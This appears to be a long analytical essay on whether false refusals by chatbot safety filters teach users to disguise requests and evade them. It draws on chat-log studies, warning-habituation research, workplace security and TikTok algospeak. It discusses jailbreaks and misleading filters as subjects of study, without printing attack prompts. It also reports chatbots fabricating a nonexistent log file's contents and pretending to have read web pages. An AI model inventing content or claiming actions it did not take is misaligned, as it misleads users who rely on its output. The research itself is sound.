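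However, none of the six users described using a workaround afterwards. Two came to accept the refusals as a machine trying to be safe, although one of them still felt that nobody could help. A third switched from ChatGPT to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which gave some guidance but went less deep than the user wanted. I would not read much into the absence of workarounds in such a small group. If a quarter of all such users disguised their requests after a refusal, a random group of six would still have an 18% chance of including none of them. People may also be reluctant to tell a researcher that they misled a chatbot.

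One user was angry when ChatGPT told them to seek help, but later thought it had been right. The survey ratings were also less negative for the long term. Users and professionals together rated the short-term effect of example refusals at 3.49 on the seven-point scale and the long-term effect at 4.07, about neutral. If resentment fades, a study that questions people minutes after a refusal will overstate how much of it remains in later conversations. But these were mostly judgements about other people's cases, and nobody followed the refused users to check whether their resentment faded.

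### Ratings and votes

Larger studies of how people react to refusals have mostly asked participants for a rating or a vote. In a 2024 experiment by Wester and colleagues, about 105 participants judged different styles of denial. According to the summary in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), they often found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than ones that gave information or redirected them. Later experiments have compared explanations and partial answers more closely.

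Pasch (2025) used about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better response. According to Kireyev's summary, refusing on ethical grounds cut a model's chance of winning from 36% to 8%, but Pasch did not adjust for differences between the prompts that models refused and those they answered. The votes also provide very little evidence about retrying, because a voter who gets one refusal and one answer has no reason to reword the question.

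Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because their models are so old, but the style of refusal that Pasch's voters disliked is still common. Li and colleagues gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, and most of the models justified their refusals on ethical grounds rather than by citing a policy or a lack of ability. Because every prompt was harmful, the study doesn't show whether models also moralise when they refuse innocent requests. That would provoke users more, since they would be reprimanded for something they hadn't done.

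Users who dislike a refusal don't necessarily try to evade the next one. A person might give a curt refusal the lowest rating and then close the window, while someone who wasn't bothered might try five more versions of the request. To connect dislike with evasion, a study would have to record both the ratings and the later behaviour of the same people, and neither Wester and colleagues nor Pasch did that.

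### Behaviour beyond the next message

The claim that false refusals teach evasion is about lasting habits, so the most useful logs would cover the same people across many conversations. O'Brien and colleagues came closest to this, although the refusals in their study had little to do with safety. They found at least one refusal in 138 of the 450 conversations in which a user seemed to expect an ability that the chatbot lacked. Most of these refusals were statements that the chatbot could not do something, such as browse the internet.

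O'Brien and colleagues selected conversations in which users asked for something the chatbot couldn't do, so the resulting 31% is not a refusal rate for programming questions. For arithmetic, running programs and producing images, they also left out users who seemed happy to receive a program instead. They warn that this makes refusals too common in these three groups.

They did not count what users did next, but they give examples. When the chatbot would not read a web page, some users pasted in the text themselves, which is purely repair. One user requested graphs of stock prices five times in a row. Another kept asking for the contents of a log file that did not exist, and after several refusals the chatbot made them up. That user may have learned that persistence works, even though the result was worthless.

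O'Brien and colleagues then checked whether the same mistake recurred from the same internet address in different conversations. The 62 conversations with requests for images or other non-text output all came from different addresses, and the chatbot had refused in 63% of them. Requests that relied on web access recurred for 18% of addresses. The chatbot had refused in only 25% of the conversations with these requests, and it sometimes responded as if it had read the page.

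One explanation is that a clear refusal teaches people to stop asking, the opposite of what we would expect if refusals taught evasion. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who met a clear refusal may instead have stopped using the chatbot altogether. Even if the first explanation is right, it may not apply to safety filters. No rewording could make that chatbot draw a picture, so users had nothing to gain by trying again, whereas rewording a request that a safety filter has blocked often works.

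Deshmukh and colleagues found that in 83% of edit trees containing a jailbreak, the first jailbreak was the opening prompt. They conclude that people typically start with a jailbreak rather than turning to one after a refusal. This counts against the simplest version of the claim, in which a user escalates immediately after being refused.

The figure is weaker evidence against carry-over, because someone who had learned a jailbreak from false refusals last month would also open with it this month. The method may also inflate the figure, because it links prompts by shared wording. If a user wrapped a short refused request in a long jailbreak text, the two versions might share too little wording to be linked, and the jailbreak would then appear to open a new tree.

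It is also hard to track the same person over time because WildChat records only a scrambled version of each internet address. Several people can share an address, and one person can use many. Deshmukh and colleagues merged addresses that had sent nearly identical prompts. This helps track someone who changes networks, but it could also merge strangers who copied the same jailbreak from a forum, making a workaround that spread between users look like one user's habit.

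## What research on warnings and workplace security predicts

Chat logs rarely cover one person for long enough to show a habit forming. Psychologists and security researchers have studied similar habits among people who face alarms, browser warnings and workplace rules that are often wrong or pointless. Their findings support two predictions, because studies of alarms and warnings mostly find that people stop paying attention, while studies of workplace rules find that people work around them. Working around a rule is much closer to evading a filter.

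### Responses to false alarms

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz tested the fable of the boy who cried wolf in laboratory experiments, described in his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and later threatened them again. After this false alarm, they showed weaker physical signs of fear. Researchers now use "cry-wolf effect" for any loss of response that follows false alarms.

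Breznitz measured fear, which doesn't always lead to action. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured whether people responded to alarms. About 90% of their participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or none.

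Matching works badly for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If a quarter of the alarms are true, a matcher responds to a quarter of all alarms more or less at random, and so misses three quarters of the real emergencies. Such a person would do better to respond to every alarm or to none, depending on how bad they think a missed emergency would be.

In the earlier example, where less than 2% of the filter's blocks were correct, a user who matched their response to that rate would take fewer than one block in fifty seriously. Most users have even less reason to take blocks seriously because they send only harmless requests. Every block they see is a mistake, however accurate the filter is across all users.

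Researchers have used tornado warnings to test whether false alarms make people complacent (the cry-wolf effect) even when lives are at stake. Forecasters track the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado follows, which was 74% in the United States over one five-year period. The equivalent for a filter is the share of its blocks that are mistakes. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used regional differences in the false alarm ratio to explain how many people tornadoes killed or injured from 1986 onwards. They found strong statistical evidence that similar tornadoes do more harm in places where recent warnings have more often been wrong, as the cry-wolf effect predicts.

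Forecasters, like filter developers, can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold. US forecasters had done so by 2017, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. As a result, they were missing more tornadoes and giving residents less notice, but Simmons still saw merit in the change because it reduced false alarms.

Contrary to expectation, *Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that neither a county's actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it received predicted whether residents of the southeastern United States took protective action. Residents' beliefs about the ratio were unrelated to the real figure, and those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

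The two studies measured different outcomes, and each has a weakness. Casualty counts don't depend on anyone's memory, but places with many false alarms may also have flimsier housing or other disadvantages that a regression fails to capture. In a survey, people who follow the weather closely may both notice more false alarms and take shelter more often. Still, the surveyed residents didn't know the actual false alarm ratio, so they are unlikely to consciously discount warnings by it. If false alarms do lead to deaths, they probably do so by affecting people's responses in a less deliberate way.

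I expect false refusals to damage trust more than tornado false alarms do, because false refusals are easier for users to recognise. Residents may well think a tornado warning was right even if the tornado missed their town by three miles, but a student who asks a chatbot about cell division and gets a refusal knows at once that the filter made a mistake.

People also react differently to one false alarm and to many. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, advises that people usually respond just as readily to the next warning after a single false alarm if they understand why it happened. But warnings about hazards with a high false alarm ratio become less effective at prompting people to act early. Both points suggest that users will respond less readily to a refusal that they have met ten times before and that gives no specific reason.

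Researchers still describe the effect cautiously. Katharina Hembach-Stunden, who worked on a recent cry-wolf study, said in Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* that there is "a lot of research that hints toward people becoming more reluctant" to respond.

### Habituation to security warnings

Habituation is a weakening response to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. It doesn't require a loss of trust. Someone who has habituated to a warning may still believe it, but no longer looks at it closely.

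In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to track people's brain activity as they saw repeated security warnings. Activity in the visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, then fell further with each repeat. The drop was smaller for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time.

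That left open whether the effect lasts beyond a single session. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, found the same pattern across a five-day week. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, combined a five-day laboratory experiment with a field test of actual behavior.

In the laboratory experiment, 15 people each lay in a scanner at the same time of day on five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. Each day they saw 260 images for three seconds each: 160 security warnings and 100 images of ordinary software. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the other half varied in colour, symbol or animation. The researchers included new software images each day to distinguish habituation to a repeated image from general tiredness.

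Participants looked at an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and about 7.4 on the fifth. Their attention partly recovered overnight, but the scans showed no significant recovery on the last day. Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline in attention.

For the field test, 102 students used their own Android phones for three weeks. Each weekday they had to install and rank three apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions that were grounds for rejecting an app, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card. They also knew that they could lose course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps.

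The students saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average, and about a third of those warnings listed a forbidden permission. At the start, students rejected 87% of the dangerous apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, and those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%.

In the statistical model that Vance and colleagues fitted to these results, each additional unchanging warning multiplied the odds of rejecting a dangerous app by e^(−0.027), a drop of about 2.7%. The students saw about 70 warnings each, and 70 such drops cut the odds by about 85%. A few false refusals a day could therefore matter if responses to them weaken at anything like this rate, but two a year probably wouldn't, especially since habituation partly wears off between exposures.

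The field test didn't measure attention, so the students might instead have learned that installing a "dangerous" app did them no harm. Two results suggest that inattention was at least part of the cause. Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline, even though it didn't make them more accurate. When the experiment ended, the students still rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6 out of 7, compared with 2 for the safe ones.

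There is also some evidence that people carry habits from one warning to another. In a 2009 laboratory study that Vance and colleagues reviewed, people remembered how they had dealt with earlier warnings and did the same with new ones, even when the risk or context had changed. The claim about false refusals depends on a similar carry-over, but the habit in this study was clicking a button that the software provided, which didn't require learning how to deceive anything.

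### Warnings that people heed

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) contradicts the impression these results might give that most people ignore most warnings. Akhawe and Felt used anonymised reports from the web browsers Chrome and Firefox to count people's responses to more than 25 million real warnings in the spring and early summer of 2013. The warnings covered sites that spread malicious software, phishing sites, which impersonate a trusted organisation to steal passwords, and sites whose identity the browser could not confirm (certificate warnings).

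| Warning | Firefox users who clicked through | Chrome users who clicked through | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% | Very rare |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% | Very rare |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% | Common |

A majority of users heeded five of these six warnings. Users in earlier laboratory studies had ignored warnings much more often, partly because browser warnings were worse then and partly because of the laboratory setting. In one of those studies, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

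The table also fits the cry-wolf effect, since in both browsers people most often ignored certificate warnings, the kind that was most often wrong. These warnings frequently came from honest but badly configured websites. Akhawe and Felt cite an earlier finding that a fifth of the thousand most popular sites using certificates triggered false warnings. People may have had other reasons for ignoring these warnings, though, and the browser reports didn't record which warnings were false.

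There is also some evidence for habituation. Chrome's most common certificate warning was about an unrecognised issuer, and users clicked through it 82% of the time. Warnings about expired certificates were less than a third as common, and users clicked through 57% of them. Users also clicked through the more common warning faster, with about half of those who did so taking 1.7 seconds or less, compared with 2.7 seconds for an expired certificate.

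Warning design can outweigh much of this. Click-through rates for the two browsers' certificate warnings differed by 37 percentage points, partly because Firefox remembered when a user had accepted a site, while Chrome warned again on every visit. A person who turned back from one site and clicked through to another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox but 90% in Chrome. Google later redesigned Chrome's warning to make the safe choice stand out, and the share of users who heeded the warning rose from 37% to 62%.

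Making a warning more tedious to dismiss seemed to matter much less. Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks to get past, and 84% of the people who made the first two clicks also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, when they see the warning, and rarely change their minds while clicking through it. If users respond to refusals in the same way, a little extra effort won't discourage someone who has already decided to get an answer.

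Technically skilled people may also be harder to deter. Users of Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, clicked through 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users. The pattern reversed for Chrome's malware warnings, so skill can't be the whole explanation. The Firefox result is still another reason not to generalise from the enthusiasts in the public chat logs to ordinary users.

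### Why a block differs from a warning

A user can obey a warning or click through it, but a block has to be accepted, defeated or avoided by going somewhere else. Users who stop paying attention to warnings still get to the website, but they can't get an answer by ignoring a refusal.

Akhawe and Felt explain that a browser shows an error page with no way to continue when it is certain of an attack, and a warning the user can dismiss when it might be mistaken. In their data, about 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings could not be dismissed. They left these out of the click-through rates because they wanted to study users' decisions, so their study doesn't measure how people responded to the pages most like a chatbot's refusal.

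Unlike browser warnings, many chatbot filters block outright, even within their safety margin. Browser makers can let people continue past a phishing warning because the person who clicks through bears most of the risk. A developer worried about biological weapons can't offer that option, because the danger is to other people.

Habituation predicts that users who have seen the same refusal message many times will skim it, miss any explanation of what went wrong, and perhaps resend the same text. This should make them worse at evading the filter, because they learn less about what triggers it. They will also find it harder to fix a legitimate request, because they overlook advice on how to reword it.

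Fallbacks are more like warnings, because the user gets an answer and can ignore the message that comes with it. After enough fallbacks, people may stop noticing that a weaker model has replaced the one they chose. Some users will then be relying on worse answers without realising it, though a developer might welcome the lack of complaints.

The cry-wolf effect predicts that, after repeated false positives, a user may stop treating a refusal as evidence that a request is dangerous. That removes one reason to respect the filter, but it doesn't give the user a way past it or a reason to look for one. To predict workarounds, we need research on how people respond when a rule interferes with their work.

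### The compliance budget

In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or didn't follow security policies. Their decisions depended most on the burden and benefit to them personally, including burdens they only anticipated. Beautement and colleagues concluded that people have a limited budget of effort for security. They comply until the effort required reaches a threshold, and then compliance falls.

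Suppose an employee is willing to spend 20 minutes a week on security, and the company has four rules that take five minutes each. The employee follows all four. If the company adds a fifth, the employee will have to skip one, and it may not be the least useful. Employees may therefore ignore an important new rule because pointless ones have already used up the time they are willing to spend.

This gives users a motive for carry-over. False refusals use up a user's patience, so the user may resist a later block even if it is justified. Habituation provides no such motive, because someone who has merely stopped reading refusals doesn't want to get past them any more than before.

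The budget also predicts that the users who get the most false refusals will resist first. Suppose each false refusal takes three minutes to sort out. At the 0.5% false positive rate used earlier, evenly spread errors would take less than an hour of a regular user's time each year, which most people would barely notice. If the same errors fell on only 5% of users, each of them would lose about an hour and a half a month, so most of the workarounds should come from that group.

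However, the evidence for a threshold is thin. Seventeen interviews can show how people think about rules, but not the point at which compliance falls, and nobody has measured how many minutes of inconvenience a chatbot user will tolerate. People might instead lose patience gradually, in which case every false refusal would do a little harm.

### When it is rational to ignore security advice

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, goes further and argues that people who ignore security advice are often making the right choice. Suppose that advice takes a user time C to follow each year, reduces the yearly chance of some harm by Δp, and that the harm costs H. Following the advice is worthwhile only if:

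C < Δp × H

Herley's first example is an attack that hits 1% of users a year, and each victim loses ten hours. Even if the advice prevents every attack, it saves the average user only 0.01 × 10 hours, or six minutes a year, which is just under one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow wastes more time than the attack does.

The same comparison for phishing shows an even larger gap. Experts told people to check web addresses for signs of a fake site. Herley calculated that if each of the roughly 180 million US adults then online spent a minute a day on this, it would cost about $15.9 billion a year, with their time valued at $14.50 an hour, twice the minimum wage. Herley estimated phishing losses at about $60 million a year, so the checking would cost around 265 times as much as it could save.

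The losses came to 33 cents per person a year. At the minimum wage, that pays for roughly 2.7 minutes of work, so perfect protection would be worth no more than that much effort a year. Banks also refunded most victims, so users had even less to gain.

Certificate warnings did worst. Herley found no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm, partly because phishing sites almost never used certificates and so did not trigger the warning. Herley wrote that all certificate errors were, to a good approximation, false positives, so users who clicked through them had judged the risk better than the experts who designed the warnings.

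These calculations depend on average losses. Herley defends using averages by arguing that experts exaggerate when they quote the worst case. That is reasonable for phishing, where the average loss is fairly stable and the victim gets the money back. It is much less reasonable for a rare disaster that has not happened yet, because the average loss so far is zero and doesn't show how large the danger is.

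The argument also assumes that security protects the person making the effort. A biology filter mainly protects strangers, so a novelist who accepts a false refusal gains almost nothing. By Herley's reasoning, nearly any effort is too much for that user. But the filter can still be worthwhile overall. At three minutes each, the 5,000 or so false refusals in the earlier example waste 250 hours, worth about $3,600 at Herley's rate, which is little to pay for even a slight reduction in the risk of a biological attack.

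So a filter can be worth having and still give the people it inconveniences no selfish reason to cooperate. Explaining the risk more vividly won't change this, because they may already understand it. To cooperate, they would need to care about other people's safety or accept the developer's right to set the rule.

### Security fatigue

People who face too many security demands may also grow weary of them and stop complying, which is known as security fatigue. Stanton, Theofanos and colleagues described it after interviewing 40 computer users, in a paper that their employer, the US standards institute NIST (2016), publicised under the title *Security Fatigue*. According to CyberScoop, they had not been looking for fatigue. Theofanos said that weariness came through in all of the data, and pointed out that people who once had a single password at work now had to remember 25 or 30.

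*How 'Security Fatigue' Affects Our Choices Online* (McNeil, 2016) reports interviews held from January to March 2011, five years before it was published, with participants from only two areas of the eastern United States. Because the study had no comparison group, it can't establish that the number of demands caused the weariness. It is better evidence of what fatigue feels like than of how common it is.

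The participants described mostly passive reactions. The Internet Society's *'Security Fatigue' Complicates the Battle Against Data Breaches* quotes the researchers as writing that fatigue "causes a sense of resignation and a loss of control". Hunton Andrews Kurth's *NIST Survey Suggests Online Users Suffer from Security Fatigue* reports that many participants also thought security should be the job of the bank or shop they were dealing with.

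Security fatigue predicts that people who meet many false refusals will give up or take whatever answer the fallback offers, because a resigned person is unlikely to put much work into disguising a request. This fits the finding that most refused users in the public chat logs sent nothing more. Fatigue affects compliance with password rules differently, since a tired employee can ignore a rule by doing nothing, while doing nothing about a filter means accepting the block.

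### Shadow security

Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed 118 interviews with staff of a large multinational organisation and found many who cared about security but thought they could not follow the official policy, so they made up their own alternatives. The researchers called this "shadow security" because official security staff and senior managers usually couldn't see it. They later found further examples in a second organisation.

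This is the closest workplace parallel to a user who misstates the purpose of a harmless request. The employee wants to get the job done and still tries to protect the company, but follows private rules that may be less secure than the employee thinks. A nurse who gives a chatbot a false reason for asking about overdoses may feel that this is just as responsible, because the nurse has decided that the question is safe and the filter is wrong.

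Someone like that can learn to mislead a filter without ever wanting to make a dangerous request. If most evasion is of this kind, many people could learn to get past filters because of false refusals, but very few would use that skill to do damage. The risk would then come mainly from users misjudging which requests are safe, or from other people copying their method.

Workarounds also mislead managers. If employees quietly find their own way to share files, the security team may think its policy works. A developer may likewise mistake a drop in complaints for an improvement in the filter.

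Such behaviour is routine in some workplaces. Blythe, Koppel and colleagues studied healthcare staff who worked around computer security, and described circumvention as "the norm" in the title of their 2014 paper, which is summarised in CPS-VO's *Science of Human Circumvention of Security* (2014). These staff had urgent work, particular professional goals and controls that got in the way, as do clinicians who use a chatbot at work.

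### How far workplace findings apply to chatbots

The compliance budget can't be applied unchanged to chatbots, because evading a filter takes time and effort, whereas an employee who ignores a rule about encrypting files saves both. A chatbot user's main loss from complying is the value of the answer they don't get.

Trying to evade a filter is worthwhile, roughly, if s × V − e is positive and higher than for any alternative, where V is the value of the answer, s is the chance of getting it and e is the effort.

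Suppose an answer would save a user 30 minutes. Disguising the request takes three minutes and works 40% of the time, so it saves nine minutes on average. If another chatbot takes one minute to open and answers the question 90% of the time, switching saves an average of 26 minutes. A user who can choose freely will switch, even though disguising the request would also save time.

Now suppose the user's employer allows only one chatbot. Evasion still gains nine minutes, but the employee can't switch to another chatbot without breaking a different rule. The employees in these workplace studies were in much the same position, since few people will leave a job over an annoying security policy. Interviews with them therefore probably overstate how often people using a chatbot at home will evade its filter.

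This calculation leaves out honesty and fear of punishment, which would discourage some people. It also assumes that users know their chances, when most can only guess. An employee who has never got past a filter may estimate s as near zero and not try until a colleague mentions something that worked.

Among permitted users, workarounds should be most common where people often need answers on a sensitive subject, have deadlines and can't switch products. A virologist whose institute pays for a single chatbot fits that description better than Minton, who could have asked several other chatbots the question about dragons. Specialists in one workplace also sit near colleagues with the same problem, so a workaround can spread quickly among them.

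## Tracing how users guess the rules and share workarounds

Before users can share a workaround with colleagues, they need some idea of what triggers the filter. Researchers call this a folk theory, meaning a user's informal explanation of how a hidden system makes decisions. Most research on folk theories is about social media, where people have had years to guess at hidden rules and a public place to compare their guesses.

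### From a surprising block to a shared theory

A folk theory about a filter typically forms when someone is surprised by a block, guesses what triggered it, tries again with that part changed, and tells other people what happened.

People also guess the rules when nobody has blocked them. In *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues (2016) interviewed 40 Facebook users about how the site chose the posts in their feeds and identified ten theories. Facebook would not explain exactly how the feed worked, and according to Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories” about how it works*, such theories often differ from the truth. The 40 users were not a random sample, so the study shows how varied the guesses are but not how common each one is.

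West (2018), in *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned*, surveyed 519 people who had experienced moderation and looked at how they sought redress. When platforms gave no clear explanation, users came up with their own, often blaming human moderators. Because everyone surveyed had already been moderated, the survey can't show how many moderated users appeal, give up or look for a workaround.

Nineteen TikTok creators described the whole sequence in interviews in June and July 2022. They had 14,000 to 554,000 followers and made videos on subjects such as sex education, autism and books. Nine had learned by trial and error which subjects they could post about, while others read the platform's guidelines or watched what other creators did. One kept having videos removed before learning that slightly different words would keep them up. Another had a video muted after naming a sex toy, and concluded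 that TikTok kept a secret list of forbidden words.

Trying again is the step most likely to mislead people, because a retry can succeed by luck, as about 36% of unchanged repeats did in the WildChat story prompts. If a useless trick succeeds equally often, and 1,000 refused users each try one of ten useless tricks, about 360 of them will get an answer. If only those 360 post about it, readers will find around 36 success stories and no reports of failure for each trick, so all ten will seem to work.

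Most people don't have the patience to test a trick properly. A user would need about 65 attempts with a trick and 65 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that it raised the success rate from 36% to 60%. One of the TikTok creators said that the platform suppressed a video ten times and promoted it on the eleventh attempt, by which time it contained a lot of coded wording. The wording may have helped, but if each attempt had a 10% chance regardless of wording, the creator would still have had a 69% chance of succeeding within 11 attempts.

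A classifier that always gives the same text the same score gives users much better feedback. When a reworded request gets through, the change in wording must be the reason, although the user may not know which of several changes mattered. So a more consistent filter is fairer to users and easier for them to learn.

Evidence about how chatbot users think filters work is still mostly anecdotal. The Hacker News commenter who said that determined attackers simply rewrite their prompts offered a folk theory about cybersecurity filters, which readers could act on whether or not it was true. When Fable 5 visibly switches to a weaker model, users at least know that a filter has fired. When a safeguard is hidden, users who have heard that it exists may suspect it whenever they get a bad answer.

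Social media users have the same difficulty with shadowbanning, in which a platform shows someone's posts to fewer people without saying so. A drop in views could mean a shadowban or a dull video. The University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning* reports that many people who believed it had happened to them felt frustrated and thought worse of the platform. Since the belief alone can cause this reaction, a platform may lose goodwill over posts it never suppressed.

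### Misspelled tags on Instagram

The best-documented workaround is coded language. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *#thyghgapp*, studied 2.5 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014 by people who promoted eating disorders. Instagram had blocked searches for some of this community's tags and added warnings to others. The community responded by misspelling the restricted tags, and the misspellings became more complex over time. Groups that used the misspellings showed 15% to 30% more participation and support than before, and their posts contained more signs of self-harm.

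*#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) then followed the spellings through more than two million posts. Unusual spellings became more frequent and moved further from the original words. Newcomers drove much of this change by adopting the most extreme spellings when they joined.

False positives may not have directly trained everyone who used a workaround. Someone who joined years after the restrictions could have picked one up without ever being blocked, and may have seen the odd spelling as just how the group wrote. Stewart and colleagues point out that distinctive language also builds solidarity and sets a group apart from outsiders, so some of the misspelling would probably have continued even if Instagram had lifted every restriction.

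Instagram restricted this material on purpose, and the users who got round the restrictions were its intended targets. The studies are therefore good evidence that a community can spread and refine a workaround for years, but they can't show whether mistaken blocks would have the same effect.

### Algospeak and mistaken removals

Mistaken blocks come up much more often in research on algospeak. Algospeak is the use of coded words, spellings or symbols to hide a post's subject from automated moderation. Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, found that creators used it to avoid what they saw as unjust penalties for harmless posts. This is evasion even when a video breaks no rule, because it hides the subject from the filter.

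One of the creators interviewed in 2022 made educational videos about sexual assault. TikTok removed a video that spelled out the word "harassment", apparently mistaking it for harassment, but left up videos that partly disguised the word. The false positive taught this creator to disguise a permitted subject, which closely matches the claim about chatbots.

The creators' methods also became more elaborate. They began by changing single words in on-screen text, captions and tags. When TikTok seemed to recognise the substitutes, they moved on to invented words, emojis, gestures and whispering. Some added a false caption about what a video showed because they believed the filter would otherwise misclassify ordinary clothing as nudity. This goes further than coded spelling because it gives the filter false information, much as chatbot users do when they invent a profession.

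Little evidence shows how well these workarounds worked. One creator put the success rate at about 90% for social commentary, but nobody posted matched videos with and without the coded language. There is firmer evidence that TikTok had identified some of the terms. In June 2022 researchers searched the app for 70 well-known algospeak terms, and three brought up a helpline number or a reminder of the rules instead of videos.

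The interviews also couldn't reveal whether users carry these skills over to forbidden material. The interviewers looked for people who already used algospeak and passed over videos showing graphic nudity, violence, crime or extremism. A creator who had learned to disguise sex education and then did the same with forbidden material would probably not have been in the sample. We have evidence that false positives lead some users with permitted content to evade a filter, but no measure of how many go on to disguise forbidden content.

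Even large news organisations disguise words to avoid filters. In *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, Erika Marzano of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle said that filters sometimes flagged its videos about drug policy or extremism almost immediately. Its staff mostly use symbols, numbers and asterisks, and avoid substitute words because these can be specific to one language or group. They do this as deliberate editorial policy, with no wish to publish anything harmful, and their audience sees a respected broadcaster routinely disguising its words.

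Algospeak probably spreads more readily than a chatbot workaround would. A coded word is useless unless viewers understand it, so every creator who uses one is also teaching it to an audience. A chatbot user only needs wording that works on the model, and can keep it private. Creators also noticed that the best-known terms were the easiest for TikTok to catch, and a chatbot user who understands this has a reason not to share a workaround.

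### Wrong theories and needless self-censorship

People who act on a wrong theory may censor themselves unnecessarily. One TikTok creator discussed abortion rights openly and was surprised that others disguised the word, asking, "you really think that they're checking that?" Another felt that even naming white as a favourite colour would require a code. Four creators used coded language in videos that they didn't think broke any rule, just to be safe.

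Users had no good way to find out whose guesses were right. University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024) explains that no public statistics exist on TikTok's moderation. It adds that creators marginalised by race, gender or sexuality have been among the most vocal about suppression. That could be because TikTok suppresses them more, because they watch more closely for suppression, or both.

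Being over-careful can still make sense for an individual creator. If disguising a word takes five seconds and a removed video wastes two hours of work, the disguise saves time overall if it prevents more than one removal per 1,440 videos. A creator who thinks the theory is probably wrong might therefore follow it anyway. This calculation leaves out the effort viewers spend decoding the disguised words. Klug and colleagues also found that algospeak often got in the way of making good content.

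Caution also keeps people from discovering their mistake. Someone who always disguises a harmless word never sees what would have happened without the disguise, and may credit it for every video that stays up. Chatbot users can have the same problem. If a biologist gave up on Fable in June 2026, the biologist's idea of what it blocked was out of date after Anthropic narrowed the biology filter in August, but the biologist could learn this only by trying again or reading about the change.

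People now use some of these workarounds even where no filter applies. The New Inquiry's *Tiktok LLM* describes a teacher who received an email in which a student had written "un-alive", a substitute used on TikTok for killing or suicide. The teacher wondered whether the student believed that nobody was supposed to say "dead" in real life. *Tiktok LLM* argues that such words are now ordinary euphemisms, chosen by people who observe a taboo about death.

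This is a kind of carry-over, since a habit formed on one platform appears elsewhere. But the student was being more careful than necessary and probably didn't intend to deceive anyone, so a researcher who counted coded words as a sign of evasion would misclassify this case.

Needless disguises can also make a filter less accurate. Suppose 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests a month use coded spellings. A classifier that treats coded spelling as suspicious will be right half the time. If folk theories then lead people to disguise another 10,000 harmless requests a month, only about 1% of coded requests will be harmful. The developer must either stop using a signal that was useful or accept far more false positives, which may persuade still more people to use the code. False positives could therefore weaken a filter even if none of these people ever made a harmful request.

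### The gateway effect of sudden censorship

The studies of coded language show workarounds spreading, but they don't follow people from harmless to forbidden material. Hobbs and Roberts (2018) came close to doing so in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, which examined China's sudden block of Instagram in September 2014. Instagram had been available until then, while Facebook and Twitter had been blocked for years.

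After China blocked Instagram, people needed a virtual private network (VPN) to keep using it. A VPN sends a user's traffic through a computer in another place. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* reports that the day after the block, members of one forum were at times posting several new VPN tutorials a minute. A day later, four of the 50 most popular free apps in China's version of Apple's app store were VPNs.

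Using data on millions of individual actions, Hobbs and Roberts found that the new VPN users went on to join Twitter and Facebook. Many had shown no interest in politics before, yet they began reading blocked political pages on Wikipedia, following Chinese activists and discussing the protests in Hong Kong. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, in which people get a tool to regain something they are used to and the tool also gives them access to other blocked content.

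A gateway effect could occur even if users felt no anger and all accepted the censor's right to make the rules. It differs from a Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it and more people end up seeing it. After the block on Instagram, fewer people in China used Instagram, because some didn't bother to find a VPN. Access rose only to other blocked material, among people who found one.

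Hobbs and Roberts set out a formal model in a supplement to their paper, but a simplified version is enough to see the logic. Let c be the effort of learning to use the tool, u the value to a person of everything that was already blocked, and v the value of whatever the censor has just blocked. The new block makes a person learn the tool if:

u ≤ c < u + v

Suppose the tool takes three hours to learn, and a person would spend one hour of effort to reach the long-blocked sites and ten to reach Instagram. Before Instagram is blocked, the long-blocked sites alone don't justify learning the tool. After the block, the tool is worth 11 hours to this person, who learns it and can then visit the long-blocked sites with almost no extra effort. If a good substitute had reduced Instagram's value to one hour, the tool would have been worth only two hours, and the person still would have had no reason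 to learn it.

This is why Hobbs and Roberts expect the strongest effects when a block is sudden and affects something hard to replace. They don't argue that censorship usually backfires, since a government that restricts access gradually or leaves people adequate alternatives may never push many of them to look for a way around it.

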